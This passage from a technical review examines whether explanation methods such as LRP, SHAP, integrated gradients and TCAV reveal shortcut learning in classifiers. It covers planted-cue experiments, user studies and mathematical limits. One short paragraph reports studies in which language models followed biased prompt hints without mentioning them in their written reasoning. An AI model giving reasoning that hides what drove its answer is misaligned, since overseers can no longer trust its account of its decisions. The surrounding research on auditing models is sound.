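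The objection is less damaging for ordinary shortcuts, because the description only has to identify the cue. If an activation helps a model recognise horses and its description mentions copyright text, the developer can remove the text from the images and check whether the model still recognises the horses.

### Searching a whole text dataset

Researchers have applied methods similar to SpRAy to language models, although not mainly to find shortcuts. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues took many next-word predictions by a small language model and calculated the gradient for each one, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to improve that prediction. They then used spectral clustering to group predictions with similar gradients. Some of the clusters matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Marks and colleagues built on this approach to produce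 thousands of circuits for automatically discovered behaviours.

Heatmaps are harder to cluster for text than for photographs, because cue words rarely have a fixed position. Adding up relevance by word would help with the cue "not", but it wouldn't help with the overlap rules, which don't depend on any particular word. Clustering lists of internal features instead avoids both problems if the model has a feature for the cue, much as using lists of channels does for images.

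A language model also lacks the small set of classes within which SpRAy compares heatmaps. Each token in an answer is one of tens of thousands in the vocabulary, and an answer can be hundreds of tokens long, so the analyst has to decide which score to explain. Only the developer can run LRP on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

Ravuru and Srivastava search whole text datasets without using attributions. A language model reads training examples and proposes patterns as small programs that return true or false, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains a negation. The researchers use statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

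On MNLI, ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were about ten times higher when this pattern was present, but neither model relied on it.

The method can find only shortcuts that a simple program can express, so it misses others, such as a preference for a topic or a style. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 no longer had the right label. Removing one pattern also often removed others, so the measured effects are upper limits for the individual patterns.

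On film reviews, the method found no shortcuts among the sentiment words it tested. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this a successful control because such words are central to the task. But a rewrite has to keep a negative review negative, so other negative words probably remained or replaced the ones removed. The result therefore does not show that the classifier ignored the original words.

The researchers also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Length, formatting and apologetic refusals were linked to whether an answer was preferred. A reward model could use these as shortcuts, but the researchers did not test whether any does.

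### Large language models

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) applies the idea behind Niven and Kao's warrants-only test to large language models. The models received only the answer choices of multiple-choice questions and still did better than random guessing. Letting them reason for longer did not significantly improve these scores.

Part of this ability may be legitimate inference. Someone who sees four answer choices can often work out what the question must have been, and the models' written reasoning often went beyond simple cues. The same strategies appeared when the models saw the full questions, so they are not just a response to missing information. But this does not show how many full questions a model would get wrong without these strategies.

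Written reasoning is the most accessible explanation of a large model's answer, but it can omit a cue that influenced the answer. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which models followed a biased hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others in which cutting the reasoning short often left the answer unchanged. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) looks for a different sign of a shortcut, namely that the model commits to an answer too early in its reasoning.

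### Questions about images

A model that answers questions about images can use a shortcut that involves both the image and the question. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on pictures of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. The first copy's pictures had red squares only to the left of the blue circle, so it could count all the red squares and ignore "left of the blue circle". The second copy's pictures also had red squares elsewhere.

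The shortcut model scored 100% on pictures like those in its training data and 49% on the other kind. On one type of question with two reference objects, it scored 8%. It still scored 100% on questions that did not involve position, which is good evidence that it had learned to ignore position.

The researchers then tested whether explanation methods could be used to distinguish the shortcut model from the sound one. MultiViz, which uses gradients, assigned about 44% of the relevance to the correct objects for both models. MultiSHAP, which uses Shapley values, assigned them 69% for the shortcut model and 62% for the sound one. An auditor who took relevance on the correct objects as a sign of sound reasoning would have preferred the shortcut model based on the MultiSHAP results.

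Part of this failure comes from the measure. Belsare and colleagues assume that a sound model should give almost no relevance to red squares in the wrong place, but a model has to detect those squares to exclude them. They also criticise the EMAP method for attributing about 60% of the shortcut model's performance to interaction between image and text. But the shortcut needs both, since the question determines what to count and the image shows how many there are.

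The two models should differ more in how they use the position words. Replacing "left of" with "right of" in the question would test this, because the shortcut model's answer should stay the same.

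## Experiments with planted shortcuts: do explanations find them?

Heatmaps helped researchers find the source tag, the blue strips and the hospital markers. These cases show that explanations can reveal a shortcut, but not how often they do. When an audit misses a shortcut, researchers have no case to report, and they have little reason to publish a heatmap that raised a false suspicion. To count both kinds of error, experimenters plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model depends on it, and check whether explanations reveal it.

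The results depend on the cue and on what the auditor knows. There are three situations:

- The auditor suspects a particular cue and wants to check it.
- The auditor suspects nothing, but the cue is plain to see, like a text tag.
- The auditor suspects nothing, and the cue is hard to see, like a slight blur.

Explanations often work in the first situation if the cue is visible. They work unevenly in the second and poorly in the third, and they can highlight a cue that the model does not use.

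### Making a model depend on the cue

A model may ignore a planted cue if it can solve the task without it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) criticise an earlier experiment that used pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the label perfectly. The experiment's designers expected a correct heatmap to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify the animals without the background, so a heatmap that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

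They address this by randomly changing labels, which makes the original features less informative. Each label stays the same with probability *r* and flips otherwise. With two classes, a model that ignores the planted cue has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. At *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, so a model that scores 95% must be using the cue.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of similar bird species. In one of the two classes, they altered part of every image by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct heatmap for these networks would have almost all of its relevance in the altered region, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its relevance in regions that covered 40% of the image,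 where a uniform heatmap would have 40%. When the researchers varied how visible the cues were, no method reliably found the faint ones, which auditors most need help finding.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of explanation on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of each dataset. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

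To confirm that a model used the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured the share that it then assigned to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if this share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every cue and class.

The explanations were of these kinds:

- Attribution methods, namely the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back).
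- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Influence functions, which estimate which training images affected a prediction most.

For the attribution methods, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity between heatmaps. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made four comparisons:

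- K-SSD compares the spurious model's heatmap for an image with the cue to an ideal map that marks only the cue. It should be high.
- CCM compares the spurious and normal models' heatmaps for images without the cue. It should be low, because identical heatmaps could not alert anyone to the problem.
- FAM compares the two models' heatmaps for images with the cue. It should also be low.
- FAM-GT compares the normal model's heatmap for an image with the cue to the ideal map for the spurious model. A high value means a false alarm.

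The table gives the range across the four attribution methods.

| Measure | Cue | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | Tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| K-SSD | Blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| CCM | Tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| CCM | Blur | 0.24–0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| FAM | Tag | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| FAM | Blur | 0.47–0.51 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.47–0.73 |
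| FAM-GT | Tag | 0.41–0.63 for knees, 0.46–0.61 for hands | | 0.73–0.81 |

An auditor who suspected that the model used the tag could therefore confirm it fairly well from a heatmap. This would not have worked for the blur, because the heatmaps barely matched the blurred region even when the model depended on it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue. The scores alone do not fully support this conclusion, because similarity was below 0.45 for three of the four methods, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But an auditor normally has no sound version of the model for comparison, and two sound models would probably also produce somewhat different heatmaps. CCM also assumes that the auditor sees only images without the cue. SpRAy covers a whole class, including the tagged images, so this result has little bearing on SpRAy, which researchers have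 tested separately on planted confounders.

When the researchers tested for each shortcut as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. For the hand X-rays, they also tested the bones and joints that a radiologist inspects. These scores did not differ detectably between spurious and normal models, so someone who did not think to test for a tag would not have discovered it. A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

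Influence functions responded to all three cues. When the researchers explained a prediction for an image with the cue, more of the most influential training images also had the cue if the model was spurious than if it was not. The auditor still has to pick an image with the cue and notice what the influential training images have in common, which is hard if it is a slight blur.

### A classifier in place of the auditor

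Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across kinds of explanation. They made artificial heatmaps, some marking exactly what each model used and others containing only noise. CCM was 0.991 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise. K-SSD was 1.000 and 0.965 respectively, so even noise appeared to detect shortcuts very well.

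Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict from a model's explanation whether the model uses a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means it found no usable information in the explanations.

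The idea comes from information theory. The lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The researchers report accuracy instead because real classifiers rarely come close enough to this minimum.

Even a perfect explanation method may not score 100%. A quarter of the test images lacked the cue and belonged to a class the cue had never marked, so a perfect heatmap would look the same for both kinds of model. With guessing on those images, the highest expected score is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 87.5%. The artificial perfect heatmaps scored 82%, and the noise scored 51%.

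They then tested real methods on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, using integrated gradients for the heatmaps.

| Shapes | Cue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square in the corner | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| dSprites | Noise over the image | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3dshapes | Square in the corner | 100% | 68% | 60% |
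| 3dshapes | Stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3dshapes | Noise over the image | 99% | 70% | 57% |

All the scores are above 50%, including those for noise, so the explanations contained information about every cue. On 3dshapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for heatmaps of images from other classes without the cue. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

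This result shows that explanations of cue-free images can be informative, but it does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 models that involved only one cue, and the researchers already knew which models had been trained with it. An auditor usually has one model and no such examples. The near-perfect scores on unrelated images also suggest that the classifier detected some general side effect of training on altered pictures, which might not help it recognise a different cue in a different model.

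### False alarms

The FAM-GT values are the most worrying of Adebayo and colleagues' results for anyone who reads heatmaps. When a normal dog classifier was given a tagged photograph, its heatmap matched the ideal map for a spurious model about as well as the spurious model's own heatmap did. With the plain gradient, the normal model's heatmap matched slightly better (0.76 compared with 0.71). Someone who saw only that heatmap would probably conclude that the model relied on the tag. TCAV was less prone to this error. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some attribution methods produce more false positives than others, and mathematical results explain some of these false positives.

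However, an explanation that highlights the planted cue in a normal model is not always wrong. A normal model in this experiment could still respond to the tag, as long as the tag rarely changed its answer. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a similar case in which researchers added a cough to recordings used to recognise emotions. The explanations located the cough well in the model that relied on it, with an average AUC of 0.92, but they also gave it some importance in a model trained on the original recordings. The researchers consider this reasonable, because that model had probably been trained on very few coughs and its scores may have shifted when a recording contained one.

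Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, argue that the problem goes much deeper, and that heatmaps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is in the picture. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions:

- a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats (confounded)
- the same watermark on half of each (balanced)
- no watermark

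The confounded networks did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones, while the balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

The researchers then generated explanations for the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average relevance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio rose from about 1 without the watermark to about 2 with it, whichever way the network had been trained. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the attribution method, while the training condition (confounded or balanced) accounted for only 2% to 3%. The explanations assigned the most relevance to the watermark in networks trained without any watermarked images.

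A further test shows one way this can happen. The researchers inverted the brightness values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and LRP with the epsilon rule now tended to assign less relevance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. As with the black Atari backgrounds, these methods assign little relevance to pixels with values near zero, which here were the bright ones. LRP with the alpha-beta rule did not show this reversal.

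The second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded condition, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The resulting networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, so they depended heavily on lightness. Yet the share of relevance on the lightness channel rose with the brightness of the test image in every condition for four of the five attribution methods. Deconvolution, an older gradient-like method, was the only method that responded to lightness solely in networks that had learned to use it.

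This is strong evidence that a model need not rely on a feature that its heatmap highlights. However, Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of the relevance. If a watermark received 3 units of evidence for "dog" and 3 against, they counted it as 6 units of importance, although its net contribution was zero. A user who can see the signs might distinguish the networks better. The balanced networks also had some reason to process the watermark, since they had to recognise animals underneath it. In comparisons that included the networks that had never seen a watermark, training explained 3% to 33% of the variation. The suggestion that the heatmaps are largely independent of the model is therefore too strong.

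These experiments also raise doubts about whether LRP discovered the source tag. The tag may have stood out in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps because it is visually salient, but the deep network's heatmaps for the same photographs focused on the horse and rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested edited pictures, so the conclusion that the classifier used the tag doesn't rest on heatmaps alone.

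### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented tokens as cues in film reviews and in online comments labelled as toxic or not. The label could depend on a single token, on a token that mattered only when another was present, or on the order of two tokens. On test examples where the cue determined the label, models trained with these cues were nearly 100% accurate. Models trained on the original text were 50% accurate on the same examples, so nothing else in them helped predict the label.

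The researchers measured how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. If the cue had two tokens, they looked at the top two. The table shows the results for short film reviews with BERT and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 95% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
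| Gradient times input | 100% | 92% | 29% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients, unknown or mask token as reference | 100% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 100% | 85% | 98% | 77% |

The best method for one model can be nearly useless for the other, and a method that finds a single token may not find a pair. Small settings also affect the results. With BERT and the ordered pair, integrated gradients found 14% of the tokens when the reference was padding and 71% when it was the mask token. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced the simplest method's success from 100% to 42%.

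These figures come from one trained model per case and concern a known cue, since the measure uses the number of planted tokens. An auditor who didn't know the cue would probably notice an invented token at the top of a list but could easily overlook an ordinary word. Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary words by making "the" or "a" determine the label of beer reviews. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used these words. People sometimes read attention weights as explanations, but these words received only 8.6% of the model's total attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

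Bastings and colleagues recommend planting a cue like the one a developer is worried about, then choosing the explanation method that finds it best. This advice is practical for suspected cues but helps less with unsuspected ones, because the developer does not know which kind to plant.

### Can people spot the shortcut?

In the best-known success, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a wolf-husky classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The experiment appears in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions, including one misclassified wolf and one misclassified husky, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations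 of the same pictures, 25 mentioned it and 3 trusted the classifier.

The cue was unknown to the students but easy to see, and almost half had guessed it without help. The experiment also had no group that answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same pictures again.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used a similar set of huskies and wolves but measured how well people could predict the model's answers. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad each significantly improved their predictions. None of the attribution methods helped people understand a model's failures on ImageNet, where the errors had more varied causes than the snow in the husky and wolf images.

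Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate a dog breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the model might use a spurious cue. The control group saw only predictions. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
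|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when participants were warned. The explanations may still have had some effect without a warning, because people who saw any of them gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. But the influence functions group also gave the normal model a 3, so these participants were more sceptical in general.

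Asking people to rate whether a model is fit for deployment only indirectly measures whether they have found a shortcut. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that participants in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked 240 people which attributes of a picture mattered to the model.

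The pictures showed two invented animals made of blocks, which differed in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape were also linked to the animal. One group saw 50 pictures arranged by the model's score, with no other explanation. A second group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, and a third saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered to change the model's answer. The concept group did worse than the first group. The counterfactual group did about as well as the first group overall, although it judged some attributes more accurately.

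The planted shortcuts were weak, so this was a hard test. Changing only the colour altered the model's answer for 7.1% of pictures, and changing only the shape altered it for 3.9%. Changing the background, which had no link to the animal, altered it for 2.6%. Sixt and colleagues did not test heatmaps, but their plain grid is a useful control for any method. If people find a shortcut just as well by sorting pictures by score, the explanation adds little.

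### Naming the cue automatically

People in these studies had to look at explanations one by one or in small groups. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) instead summarises many explanations in words. The method keeps the 10% of each recording that matters most to the classifier, and six audio-language models describe it. A text model then combines the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into a few concepts, and the method keeps the concepts that at least three of the six models support.

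The researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied the target. They then tested each classifier with and without the extra sound to find out which had learned the shortcut. Recall here is the average of the recall for the target and the recall for all other sounds.

| Target and extra sound | Recall with the extra sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept in the output |
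|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The first four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the method clearly identified three of the cues. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", which is vague but could prompt someone to listen to the recordings. This is a good result for cues that an auditor does not suspect but can easily perceive. The experiment did not include cues as subtle as a slight blur.

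The method also correctly left out the clock, which the dog classifier had not learned to use, but this is only one test for false alarms. The researchers also trained five comparison classifiers without the extra sounds. None of those sounds appeared in the output, but the recordings didn't contain them either. A stricter test would take an applause classifier that ignores laughter and explain its predictions on recordings that contain laughter. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test when they showed tagged photographs to a normal model.

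## What mathematics and randomisation tests say about attribution maps

In the planted-cue experiments, heatmaps often highlighted a watermark that the network had not learned to use as a shortcut. Mathematical results partly explain this. A model may need a feature that has no link to the label, and models that behave very differently can have the same attributions. Some LRP rules also lose most of the information in a network's upper layers. These problems affect SpRAy too, because its only input is heatmaps.

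### Noise that the model subtracts

Suppose a label z is either 1 or −1. One feature is the label plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and another is the same noise alone, x₂ = η. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because the noise cancels and the output is exactly z. Yet x₂ by itself carries no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and LRP's basic rule gives them relevances of 4 and −3. If the label is −1 and the noise is still 3, the inputs are 2 and 3, and their relevances are 2 and −3. The second input gets the same large relevance for both labels.

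Haufe and colleagues described this example in 2014. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out what common explanation methods do with a more general version, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best weights then satisfy w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂. If the noise is three times as large in x₁ as in x₂ and the correlation is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature in magnitude, so looking only at the top-ranked features would not exclude the suppressor.

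Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to x₂ when the noise is correlated. So does pixel flipping, a standard test of explanations, which treats a feature as important if removing it makes the predictions worse. The few methods that give x₂ exactly zero importance all use statistics of the training data as well as the model. The pattern method, for example, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the simple example, the output always equals the label, which is unrelated to the noise, so x₂, which contains only noise, has zero covariance with the output.

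The relevances LRP assigns depend on the reference input used in deep Taylor decomposition. For the input (4, 3), one valid reference is the noise alone, (3, 3), which gives relevances of 1 and 0. Finding this reference requires estimating the noise from the data. A variant called PatternAttribution does this, but the randomisation tests below revealed a different weakness in it.

### Facts about the model and facts about the data

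The model does use x₂, however. Setting x₂ to zero in the first example changes the output from 1 to 4, so a map that gave it no relevance would misdescribe the model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of a feature's importance, its influence on the model's decision and its statistical relationship with the label. The map is right about the influence of x₂ on the decision, and is wrong only if someone reads it as showing a statistical relationship with the label.

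The reply is correct, but an auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know both whether the model uses a feature and whether that feature is itself associated with the label. Both are true of a shortcut cue, but a suppressor is used without being associated with the label. The cat-and-dog networks trained with a balanced watermark may have used its plain parts as a suppressor, to make out the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" these networks would be unnecessary and could make them worse, since they were just as accurate on pictures without a watermark.

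*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods which assign importance to suppressors cannot be used to answer questions about confounding. That is true of a map on its own, but an auditor who has spotted a cue can also count how often it occurs in each class and add it to an image as it would naturally occur. In the example, adding noise raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged. If a model used the cue as a shortcut, adding it would move the output towards one class, as happened when researchers pasted a source tag onto a picture of a car.

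A model that uses a suppressor can still become less accurate if the suppressor changes. If someone replaces the second sensor, so that x₂ records unrelated noise of the same size, the model's output contains both noises and its error variance is twice that of a model that uses x₁ alone. So a heatmap that highlights a suppressor points to something the model depends on, though not to a shortcut.

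### Different models with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output minus its average over some baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

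SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. With a single feature and a baseline of zero, both give f(x) − f(0). Here are four models that a small network could represent, explained at x = 1.

| Model | Output from x = 0 to 0.8 | Output from x = 0.8 to 1.2 | Attribution at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 | 1 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 0.8 | Rises to 1.2 | 1 |
| C | Rises from 0 to 1.2 | Falls to 0.8 | 1 |
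| D | Falls from 0 to −0.2 | Rises to 0.2 | 0 |

A feature can have a positive attribution whether the output rises, falls or stays the same as the feature increases. In Model D, the feature has an attribution of zero even though the output is sensitive to it.

The theorem needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second. A user then tries to tell two behaviours apart, such as "the output ignores this pixel" and "the output changes with it", by applying some rule to the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues define the rule's specificity as its lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity as the same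 for the second. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and always answering "changes" achieves 0% and 100%. "No better than guessing" means that no rule can guarantee better results than these guesses for every possible model, so it doesn't imply that attributions are wrong half the time for the networks people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested more typical cases. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution differed from that of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing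 on images.

The image results have limited bearing on source tags, because slightly changing one pixel is very different from removing a whole tag. Completeness can even help measure the effect of removing the tag. If the reference for integrated gradients is the same photograph with the tag edited out, the attributions of the tag's pixels add up to exactly the tag's effect on the model's output. But anyone who can make that reference already suspects the tag, and could get the same number by running the model on both versions and subtracting the outputs.

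Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar. Their theorem does not cover linear models, gradients when the change is tiny, or repeated queries. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough queries will reveal whether it depends on a feature. By their formula, when one feature varies by 5% and the rate is at most 1, five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output. Testing ten pixels that can vary together takes roughly 20,000 queries. A named cue takes far fewer queries to test than an unnamed one, so even an unreliable map is useful if it supplies a good candidate.

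The theorem does not cover LRP, whose relevances add up to the output itself and involve no baseline distribution. It also concerns one explanation of one input, whereas SpRAy uses explanations from a whole dataset. At x = 0.5, models A, B and C in the table have attributions of 0.625, 0.5 and 0.75, so a second explanation tells them apart. More explanations narrow down the model, but its behaviour between the explained inputs remains undetermined unless something limits how sharply the output can bend.

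### Results from 2025 and 2026

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make that last condition precise. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways a plausible model could behave. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. These explanations become informative once the functions have limited gradients and curvature, or the trees have limited depth. For example, suppose the slope of a one-feature model changes by at most 2 per unit. Its gradient then predicts the effect of changing the feature by 0.1 to within 2 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.01. Without a limit on curvature, the error in that prediction could be arbitrarily large.

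*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers check such conditions and report them with the explanation. In its medical diagnosis example, SHAP values come with information on how stable they are and whether they connect to the prediction at all. They can connect to it only if the features do not interact strongly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If two features are near copies, one good model may rely on the first and another on the second. Any ranking shared by both models is then wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know which feature matters in nature. It matters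 less for an audit of one particular model, because the map should differ between a model that uses the tag and one that uses the horse.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application, and LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, but the applicant reasonably believes the opposite. They prove that if the applicant is right and LIME fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar application, though it may still be right for this one. Counterfactuals and anchors (rules that fix the decision locally) can show slightly more, that the model makes a wrong decision on some similar application. Most models do, so the bank has little reason to reverse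 its decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that are strong enough: incorrect data about the applicant, relevant facts that the model never received, and disagreement among equally good models. If 30 of 100 such models would approve the loan and 70 would reject it, at least 30 are wrong about this applicant, whichever decision the data warrant.

They do not discuss LRP or image classifiers, but shortcuts show the same gap in reverse. A classifier that uses a tag to recognise a horse in a photograph gives the right answer for that image. Evidence of the shortcut is therefore a reason to doubt its answers on other images, not the answer that the heatmap explains.

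### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the original. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the examples, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

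| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs change almost at once, but the outline of the object remains |

The last row matters for LRP because LRP's basic rule is the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. Both methods in that row multiply by the input, so a bright object stays visible whatever the weights are. Someone who ignored the signs of the attributions could easily mistake a scrambled network's map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Clark and colleagues found the same resemblance for LRP in their watermark experiments.

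### Why some LRP rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several LRP rules also fail the test, and explained why. The positive-part rule's shares for a layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Each multiplication mixes the relevances again, which makes the mixtures more alike.

Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer. In each layer, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. The table shows how much of the relevance reaches the first neuron when all of it starts at one neuron or the other, as it would for two different classes.

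| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the two classes have almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of such matrices approach a matrix of rank one, so every starting vector ends up as a multiple of the same map. On VGG-16, the positive-part rule produced practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image.

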